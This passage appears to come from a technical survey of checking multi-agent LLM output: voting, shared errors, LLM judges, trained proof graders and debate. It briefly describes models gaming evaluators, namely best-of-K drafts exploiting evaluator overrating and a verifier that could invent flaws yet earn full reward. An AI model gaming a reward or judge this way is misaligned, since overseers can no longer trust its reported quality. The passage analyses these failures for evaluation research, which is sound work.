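Besides using self-consistency to pick an answer, many systems treat the share of matching samples as a measure of confidence and accept an answer when that share is high. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers to see whether this is safe. The 53 participants in a graduate course had put questions to three models of the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

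Accuracy rose with agreement, but the link was weak (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59), and it was weakest for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and its answers were slightly more accurate. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who put the question to GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, so bad luck in sampling did not cause these errors.

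Some of this agreement reflected an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them, and both models tested chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was listed there. Developers can easily repeat this test on any of their own multiple-choice checks.

Models from another company made some of the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed the same 14 of 46 shared questions, and they picked the same wrong option on 10 of the 14, where chance would give about five. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a similar result. For Claude Opus 4.7 the overlap was 6 of 12, which is too few questions to support a firm conclusion. Some of the questions are probably faulty. On one, all four models answered D, but the official answer is B. If the official answer is wrong, the apparent shared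 error is a correct consensus, and we can't tell from the votes alone whether this is the case.

Agreement is still useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

### Questions that every model misses

A vote can only return an answer that at least one model gave. If all the models miss the same questions, and these make up a share β of the total, no vote, and no program that picks a model for each question, can be right on more than 1 − β of the total. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this ceiling with models current in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

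| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Missed by all | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts are small. For the programming problems, the true share could lie anywhere between 2.6% and 17.6%.

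The ceiling didn't limit accuracy on the multiple-choice GPQA questions, because at least one model answered each question correctly. With four options and 52 models, at least one will almost always pick the right letter, if only by guessing, and a majority vote still fails whenever most of the models agree on a wrong one. Chen then removed the options and had the models write their own answers. All the models got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded these answers, so errors shared by the graders may have affected the count.

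The pairwise correlations that researchers usually report also don't determine β. Suppose three models answer four questions and each misses two. If model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 2 and 3, each pair shares one miss, but no question is missed by all three. If C misses 1 and 4 instead, each pair still shares one miss, but all three models miss question 1. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that 2.1% of the problems would be missed by all 67 models, but the observed rate was 5.2%. The number of effective votes is also a function of pairwise correlations, so it can't be used to determine how often a whole panel fails together.

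The ceiling applies only to systems that return one of the answers they were given. An agent that combines the sound halves of two flawed proofs can exceed it, but someone then has to check the new proof, because it was not among the answers voted on.

### Why a shared error doesn't appear in the scores

When evaluators disagree, a developer can tell that at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves, for evaluators that give numerical scores, that an error they all share does not show up as disagreement. Suppose three models give a research report 8, 8 and 9 points out of 10. The report may deserve about 8, or it may deserve 5, with all three models adding three points for its confident tone. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases.

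In general, each score is the sum of the true quality *q*, an error *c* that all evaluators share and an error *u* specific to one evaluator. Raising *q* and lowering *c* by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can separate the two. Averaging over *J* evaluators reduces the variance of the individual error to Var(*u*)/*J* but doesn't change Var(*c*). Likewise, extra reviewers of the refund message read the same text, so they added no new evidence about the payment.

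Shared errors do more damage when agents write many drafts and submit the one with the highest score, because this favours drafts that the evaluators overrate. If the error in the evaluators' average score is roughly normal with variance *v*, the best-scoring of *K* drafts has a score that exceeds its true quality by at most √(2*v*·ln *K*) on average. This excludes any constant bias. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the limit by about 70%. Adding evaluators reduces *v*, but never below the variance of the error they share.

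Measuring the shared error takes evidence from outside the panel. One stronger judge isn't enough, because its mistakes would look the same as an error the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures, preferably of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate model. Their errors should be independent of each other and of the panel's.

The other option is to add an assumption about the claims themselves. Gorbett and colleagues do this to detect some shared errors without any labels. They ask both models about two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the check can show this without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both accept the true claim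 as well. The check then proves that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6% of pairs. It misses the other four pairs, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. The program that computed 2^x passed every test for a similar reason, since the relation being tested holds for both 2^x and e^x.

In the experiments, the check caught 71% to 98% of the false agreement between written verdicts, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything, and the share fell to 30% to 78% after correcting for that. The method will work less well for better models, because a model that rarely contradicts itself makes mostly consistent errors. It also needs pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and a language model writing the pairs may get some wrong.

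### Where voting has worked

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides strong evidence in favour of voting. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and the paper compared several methods of selecting the right one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen's own majority answer was right on 11. Consensus among Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each of which solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, led to the right answer on 17, the most any selector could have achieved with those candidates. On 674 olympiad problems, the score rose from 65.4% to 72.6%. Consensus also matched the strongest of four specially trained verifiers on MATH-500 and beat all four on GPQA. The four included process reward models, which score a solution step by step and need labelled training data.

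Voting works here because correct answers always match and wrong ones usually differ. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely give the same number. Liu found that the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer on none of 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems and 3.0% of the GPQA questions. Liu describes the rate as near zero for competition mathematics, but it was 4.0% on the olympiad problems, higher than on GPQA.

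The multiple-choice results are harder to trust. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options, the panel agreed on a wrong answer in 14.3% of cases. Liu attributes this to the limited number of options, but four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only about once in 729 tries. The consensus was right on only 46% of the questions, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of the panel, scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro questions in Chen's study. Something in the set-up may have lowered the models' scores, possibly on GPQA too, where the consensus scored about 36%.

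The voters also need to be about equally good. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of very different ability. On MMLU-Pro questions, a trio's majority vote scored on average 10 points below its best member, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. In Liu's experiment, some of the gain on AIME probably came from panel members that were better at these problems than Qwen, although Liu also reports an advantage at matched accuracy.

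Voting has had its most striking success on very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and returned a single move with the resulting position. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of all others.

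If a reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.999, a run without voting would contain about 1,050 errors. With a lead of three votes, about one step in a billion would go wrong. The chance of any error in the whole run would then be about 0.1%, and the actual run had none.

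This calculation again assumes independent errors, an assumption the researchers had tested by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps. No step went wrong both times. They also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. If the model had preferred a wrong move on even one step, more votes would have confirmed the error and the run would have failed.

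Few tasks for teams of agents are like this puzzle, where every move has one right answer under the given strategy and a program can count votes by exact comparison. Two correct chess programs will almost never be identical, and two good literature reviews certainly won't be, so voting on them requires another check to decide which outputs count as the same. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt, and they leave open how well the method would work if the agents had to find the strategy themselves. Agents given a wrong strategy could follow it without error and agree on every move.

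## Language models as judges

When outputs differ too much for a vote, a language model acting as an "LLM judge" can assess whether a single output is good enough. The verifier that ended the AG2 team's conversations and the chief technology officer agent that approved ChatDev's programs were both LLM judges.

### What the judge sees

A judge is usually an ordinary model prompted with at least the task and the output. Developers may add a rubric (a list of requirements or a marking scheme), a reference answer, a log of what the agents did, or tools for opening files and running code. The judge returns a verdict or a score, usually with reasons.

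A reference answer can make a large difference to how well a language model grades. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had language models grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with human grades using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without either. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow it. In *QED-Nano* (2026), where a small model graded proofs during training, adding a reference solution also made the grading slightly worse, as measured against another model's grades.

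Judges also do better when given a record of how the agents worked. *MAS-Loop* (2026) describes a small judge trained to choose between multi-agent systems. It did worse than much larger general models when given only a system's design, with its roles and tools. With the log of an actual run, it matched or slightly beat a judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that was given the same log. Judging from the log took about four times as many tokens as judging from the design alone.

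More detail doesn't always improve a judge's verdicts. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models checked their own work by reading either the final answer alone or the whole chain of reasoning. Reading the reasoning improved verdicts in mathematics and coding but made them much worse on instruction following, where a model can plan to obey a constraint and then break it in its output.

A judge that grades each step resembles a process reward model, which developers train on solutions with scored steps. For each new step, a process reward model returns a number, typically an estimate of how likely a correct result is from there, without explaining it or following instructions. (An outcome reward model scores finished outputs in the same way.) A developer can adapt a judge to a new kind of task by rewriting its prompt, while a process reward model trained on mathematics may give meaningless scores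 to agents that search the web.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose 30% of the candidate outputs are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the outputs it accepts are right.

Developers often let the agents try again until the judge accepts something. This produces more accepted outputs, but they are no more likely to be right. Each attempt is right 30% of the time and is checked by the same judge, so the first accepted output is right with probability 0.27/0.41, or 66%, however many attempts it took. With one attempt per task, users get a right output on 27% of tasks, a wrong one on 14% and nothing on the rest. With unlimited attempts, they get a right output on 66% and a wrong one on 34%.

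Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, worked out this limit for imperfect verifiers in general. Their experiments used test suites, but the same reasoning applies to LLM judges. A weak model therefore can't match a strong one by resampling if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted answers.

In practice, resampling tends to lower the figure, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agents are right 60% of the time on the easy half of the tasks and never on the hard half. The first attempts that the judge accepts are still right 66% of the time. But if the agents keep trying until the judge has accepted an output for every task, they end up with right outputs for 87% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or 44% overall. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern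 in their data. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

Lowering the judge's false acceptance rate does the most to make its acceptances reliable. If the judge accepted only 10% of the wrong outputs instead of 20%, 79% of the outputs it accepted would be right. If it still accepted 20% of the wrong outputs but accepted every right one, that figure would rise only to 68%. One way to lower false acceptance is to ask the judge several times and accept an output only if every answer is yes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that requiring unanimity made acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote caught more of the correct proofs.

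Averaging repeated gradings also removes some of the noise in a judge's scores. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the correlation between one small model's grades and human grades on 90 proofs rose from 0.56 for a single grading to 0.73 for the average of five. As with repeated votes from one model, averaging doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time.

### Judging long outputs by a rubric

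The judge's error rates in the calculation were made up. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured real ones with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 agent outputs, each paired with one requirement. The outputs are research reports of about 7,000 tokens and coding-agent logs of about 49,000 tokens. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its requirement. They agreed in 90.4% of cases, and a further review settled the rest.

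In an example Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret payment key. A hidden instruction tells the agent never to reveal such keys or mention this rule. The agent refuses and cites the rule as its reason. This violates the requirement that the agent keep its instructions secret, but the judge passes the output because the agent has not revealed the key.

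The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. A judge that marks every requirement as met therefore scores 50%.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
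| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best judges therefore did about as well as people. The comparison slightly favours the people, since their own labels helped determine the final ones. But Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and agents in ordinary use will encounter such requirements.

When the judges erred, they either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or demanded things that the requirement didn't mention. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude mostly erred on different items. The errors of any two judges overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs, which is probably still more than chance would produce. This is more encouraging for panels of judges than the correlations in the previous section, perhaps because an explicit requirement leaves less room for a shared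 misconception.

Checking several requirements in one call costs less but can reduce accuracy. When Peng and colleagues combined four or five requirements for a coding log in a single call, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Combining requirements made little difference on research reports.

A rubric also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a task has 20 requirements and the judge has an independent 95% chance of being right on each, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. In practice, the overall verdict will be right more often than that, because errors cluster and some don't change it, but its accuracy can still be well below the judge's accuracy on single requirements.

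### When the evidence is in the files

Many agent outputs aren't text. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. It compared two checkers with human verdicts on 120 finished tasks. An LLM judge read the log of the agent's actions, picked out the steps that seemed relevant and looked at the screenshots. A programmed check read the application's state directly, such as the contents of a spreadsheet cell. The programmed check agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the LLM judge agreed with it on 95.

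On single requirements, the two were much closer, at 97.3% and 92.2%. The judge typically missed details that are tiny on a screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and the spreadsheet would look almost right.

The judge did worse partly because it saw pictures while the program read the data. The choice of tasks also favoured the program, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that required visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The first versions of the programmed checks agreed with people only 85.2% of the time. In 450 practice runs, a language model's verdicts helped to expose 76 cases in which the check was at fault, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of them, after which agreement rose to 94.1%. An LLM judge can therefore be useful for testing a programmed check even when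 it is the worse checker.

The obvious next step is to give the judge the same access as the program. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four judges that differ in what they can inspect. The agents had to produce the kind of spreadsheets and presentations a junior investment banker makes, and two bankers independently decided whether the results met each of 2,464 requirements. Another 396 requirements came from personal-assistant tasks such as booking appointments and sending messages.

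| Judge | What it can inspect | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The log of the agent's actions | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | The files and the agent's own tools, in any order | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Gandalf is the researchers' own judge, and others can't repeat the comparison on the assistant tasks because the researchers haven't released them. The pattern still makes sense. A sent message appears in the log but may not change any file, which would explain why Archipelago did so badly on the assistant tasks and AutoRubric did well. For the banking tasks, the extracted text held most of the evidence, and live access added little. When Dücker and colleagues removed Gandalf's access to the environment's special tools,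 its accuracy on those tasks didn't measurably change, probably because the agent had already saved the relevant data to files.

No judge was good at everything. All four had trouble tracing a number from one file to another, with error rates between 14% and 29%. Gandalf's published scores with Gemini 3 Flash on the banking tasks imply that it accepted about 13% of the unmet requirements and rejected about 7% of the met ones. A newer model isn't always a better judge. Gandalf was less accurate with GPT-6.1-Sol than with GPT-5.4 or even GPT-5.4 Mini.

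### Checking every step of a team's work

A judge can intervene while the agents are still working, which should help in principle because an early error can spoil everything that builds on it. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on six multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-5 Mini. At each step, the system produced three possible continuations, and a verifier chose the one to keep. A step was either one agent's contribution or a full round of work. The verifier was an LLM judge (also GPT-5 Mini), an outcome reward model or a process reward model. The tasks were competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants.

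Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that step-by-step verification doesn't consistently improve results. With the LLM judge, the average score rose in 29 of 36 settings, but the effects were erratic. In a debate on AIME 2025, the agents solved 62% of the problems without verification, 63% when the judge chose each contribution and 53% when it chose whole rounds. For the MAS-Zero system, the three figures were 36%, 42% and 28%. Each figure is an average of only three runs. An AIME set has 30 problems, so a single problem changes a run's score by at least three points.

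The process reward model raised the average score in only 16 of the 36 settings. This probably reflects its training more than a weakness of process reward models in general. It was trained on single models' solutions to mathematical problems, with no examples from teams of agents. It was also small, with 7 billion parameters.

In the presentation by Venkataramani and colleagues, verification mainly helped the systems reliably solve problems they had previously solved only some of the time. Problems that were too hard for them stayed unsolved. This is partly to be expected when a judge chooses among three candidates. A perfect judge would succeed in 87.5% of cases if each candidate were right half the time, but in only about 6% if each were right 2% of the time.

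Giving the judge only the current step was often about as useful as giving it the full history. For systems with long histories, a summary gave better results at lower cost.

Step-by-step checks have looked better with single agents. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a verifier chose each action from up to nine candidates. Agents succeeded more often as the number of candidates grew, on both a customer-service test and a command-line test. An agent's next action, such as a command or a database query, may be easier to judge than one contribution to a debate.

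### Strict and lenient judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists three familiar biases of LLM judges: they favour answers in certain positions, long answers and answers they wrote themselves. Developers can reduce position bias by shuffling the options and avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but it is harder to know how strict a judge is.

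In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive current models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with human raters on seven sets of graded texts. On six of the seven, all three models graded lower than the raters on average. For essays by learners of English, the models chose the same level as the raters 14% to 30% of the time, while a human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated many of the errors. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria don't mention, in which case the models' grades differed mainly because the models lacked that information.

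With proofs, judges often err in the other direction. Even with a marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 scored the doctored solutions of Ospanov and colleagues 2.2 points too high out of 7, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored them 1.4 too high, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.7 too low. Versions of the same model can also differ. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. A team that switches judges halfway through a comparison may therefore mistake a difference in grading for progress.

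Telling the judge to be strict does not reliably make it more accurate. On the coding logs of RuVerBench, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2 points.

### Is judging easier than producing?

People who use one model to check another of similar ability usually assume that judging is easier than producing. This is true of some tasks, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. *MAS-ProVe* also reports some evidence for it. On AIME 2024, the six systems averaged 66% without verification. The average rose to 71% when GPT-4o Mini, a much weaker model than the one doing the work, chose among the agents' contributions, and to 74% when GPT-5 Mini was the judge.

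Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that people can find a flaw in a proof without knowing a correct one, and that a single flaw is enough to reject it. They add that checking whether a claimed flaw is real is easier than finding one.

A judge should accept a proof only if every step is sound, so a judge that raises a false alarm on only 1% of sound steps will reject about a third of correct 40-step proofs. Making it more tolerant would reduce these rejections but let more real errors through. The judge's advantage over the author shrinks as the work gets longer, and agent logs are very long.

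Sometimes the judge has to do the task itself. To check how much the man at the market spent on goats and cows, it has to work out the sum, and it may make the same mistake as the agents. The drop from just under 0.70 to 0.53 in the olympiad experiment probably has the same cause, since a judge without a reference must work out for itself what a complete proof would need. If the judge can't see the decisive fact, as with the unsent refund, it can't judge the output, however easy the task was.

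Judging work is also harder for the model that has just produced it. When Shao and colleagues asked their model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Although the model could use outside criticism, it had to learn to criticise its own work.

### Trained proof graders

This work on proofs is probably the best case for LLM judges so far. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them without a reference solution. Shao and colleagues built its verifier in several stages:

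1. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
2. They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then grade it. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its own grade and *s* the mathematician's.
3. This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could invent a flaw and still get full marks for the right grade. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the reward by its score.
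4. They used the verifier to train the author of the proofs, and rewarded the author for assessing its own work honestly as well as for good proofs.

As the model writing the proofs improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier review the flaws it reported. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the attempts that gave the lowest grade, the proof got that grade. If no attempt found a real flaw, the proof got full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with theirs.

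For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each 64 times and rewrote the most promising ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were over. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each of 24 problems from three competitions and accepted 20 as full solutions, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. All 20 had passed every check, and for most of the others the system had found the real flaws. The record is impressive but short. Even if no wrong proof passed, 20 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to 14% among proofs that pass.

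Other results from the project are weaker evidence, because a trained model did the grading. The meta-verifier's rating of the verifier's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the verifier was trained to get higher ratings from that same meta-verifier. The verifier also supplied the scores in a comparison where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls this kind of test circular and recommends a different judge or human grades for the final evaluation.

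Later work has made proof graders cheaper but hasn't removed the doubts about them. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports that the best inexpensive open-weight judges agree with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models do, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Assigning partial credit is harder. When Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on artificially flawed proofs, its agreement with the correct grades rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with a reference solution, but stayed near zero without one. Some of the training proofs were for the same six problems used in the test, so the gain on new problems could be smaller. They got a larger gain by having a model argue for each possible grade and then rate the arguments. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's agreement from about 0.46 to 0.63, but did not improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, which was already 0.66.

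These results look much worse than DeepSeekMath-V2's, but the two tests are very different. A doctored solution is mostly a correct proof with a few subtle faults, and the grader must decide how many points to deduct for each. DeepSeekMath-V2 only had to recognise when one of its own proofs was complete, and it could try 64 times. Models have also improved at mathematics since Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the gap between graders and experts may be smaller now.

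### Correcting a judge's scores

Developers often want to know their agents' success rate rather than whether one particular output is right. Even a mediocre judge can be useful for this if people also label a small random sample of the outputs.

Let *p* be the true share of right outputs, *t* the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

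*A* = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*, so *p* = (*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The judge from the earlier example accepts 41% of all outputs, with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. The formula gives (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30, which is the true share. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it for imperfect medical tests. Another method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts from 41% the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and that of the human labels on the small sample, which is 11 points here. It doesn't need the two error rates.

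Both methods need a large enough human sample. If the sample's estimate of *f* is 0.15 instead of 0.20, the formula gives 35% instead of 30%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a judge's verdicts can add. By its formula, an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge in this example makes 100 human labels about as informative as 174. This gain is useful but too small for the judge to replace nearly all human labelling. It is limited because the judge's error rates are uncertain. If they were known exactly, the judge's verdicts alone would be enough.

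Shen and colleagues therefore estimate *p*, *t* and *f* together and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Allowing different error rates for high- and low-confidence verdicts reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The method introduces a small bias, which persists even with more data if the range is wrong.

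All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled sample as on everything else. This stops being true when the agents change, when the tasks change, or when training rewards the agents for producing outputs the judge accepts, so developers have to label a new sample each time. Correcting the success rate also doesn't correct individual verdicts, so developers can learn that about 14 of every 41 accepted outputs are wrong without knowing which ones.

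## Claims passed from one agent to another

When a checker approves a wrong output partway through a team's work, the next agent treats it as a fact, and later agents build on it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program the team ran returned the right pair, Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

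### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and the result is right only if all ten are. The team then succeeds in 0.95^10, or 60%, of cases. If a check after each step catches four errors in five and repairs them before the next agent reads the result, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the team succeeds in 0.99^10, or 90%, of cases. If the check also introduces an error into one correct step in a hundred, the team succeeds in only 82% of cases.

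These figures assume that errors are independent and that the check is equally likely to catch any of them. Neither assumption holds when agents share a context. One false premise can cause several errors in the same run, so for the same average error rate, the errors are concentrated in fewer runs and more than 60% of runs may be free of them. But a checker that reads the same false premise will tend to accept whatever follows from it. If half of all errors come from such premises and the check never catches those, the error rate per step falls only to 3%, and the team succeeds in 74% of cases instead of 90%.

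Of the 3,044 local errors that Huang and colleagues found in recorded runs, agents carried 17.6% into later work without repairing them. The share was slightly higher in successful runs (51 of 225, or 23%) than in failed ones (485 of 2,819, or 17%), so a team can pass on an error and still succeed. But the study excluded errors that decided the outcome by themselves, so it can't show how often a passed-on error ruins a run.

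### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

In a debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, usually for two or more rounds. A vote then decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of revising from that of voting by comparing debates among five agents with a vote on the agents' first answers. Debate beat a single agent in most set-ups, but the vote alone did better than debate on average across seven benchmarks.

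They explain this with a model in which agents only count answers. An agent's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. The agent hears five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five are right, so 9 of the 15 balls are now for the right answer, which is again 60%. If all five are wrong, the agent's belief in the right answer drops to 40%, and if all five are right it rises to 73%, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

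The proof assumes that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself, and that no agent can tell a good argument from a bad one. Most replies reject the second assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that beliefs drift toward the right answer if agents give more weight to confident peers and those peers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) produces the same drift by training models for debate, so that their own criticism of the arguments favours the right answer.

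Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a special case and work out what a debate has to achieve. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and in 15 of the other 30 at least one agent has the right answer. If discussion rescues 6 of those 15 but talks the group out of 4 of the 70, it gains two questions. If it talks the group out of 8, it loses two. (Discussion can also produce a right answer that no agent had at the start, which this example leaves out.)

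When agents read each other's reasoning, the gains and losses in accuracy can cancel exactly. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents that did this with agents that reconsidered their answers alone. Over 4,900 questions, reading the others' reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that corrected themselves in isolation did clearly better than agents that debated.

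| Study | Models and questions | Without discussion | With discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 76.9% (vote) | 73.8% (best debate format) |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, seven benchmarks | 72.4% (vote) | 69.9% (best debate format) |
| *Not All Flips Are Conformity* | 4,900 questions | 77.35% (reconsidering alone, then a vote) | 77.35% |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU questions | 66.7% (reconsidering alone) | 60.7% |
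| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, eight question sets | 71.6% (vote of 20 samples) | 74.8% |

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for debate, but most of the gain comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, debate led by an average of 0.8 points.

Teams of different models may benefit more from discussion than teams of identical ones. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical agents overturned 42.9%. But debate had no advantage over a vote among nine independent samples, which used about a third as many tokens. Most of these experiments used small models, and stronger ones may be better at recognising a good argument.

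Discussion also makes agreement among agents weaker evidence that their answer is correct. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), agents that debated were unanimously wrong more often than agents that reflected alone, and repeated rounds reduced the number of effectively independent voters. Developers who want to use agreement to measure confidence should therefore record each agent's answer before the discussion begins.

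### How a correct minority loses

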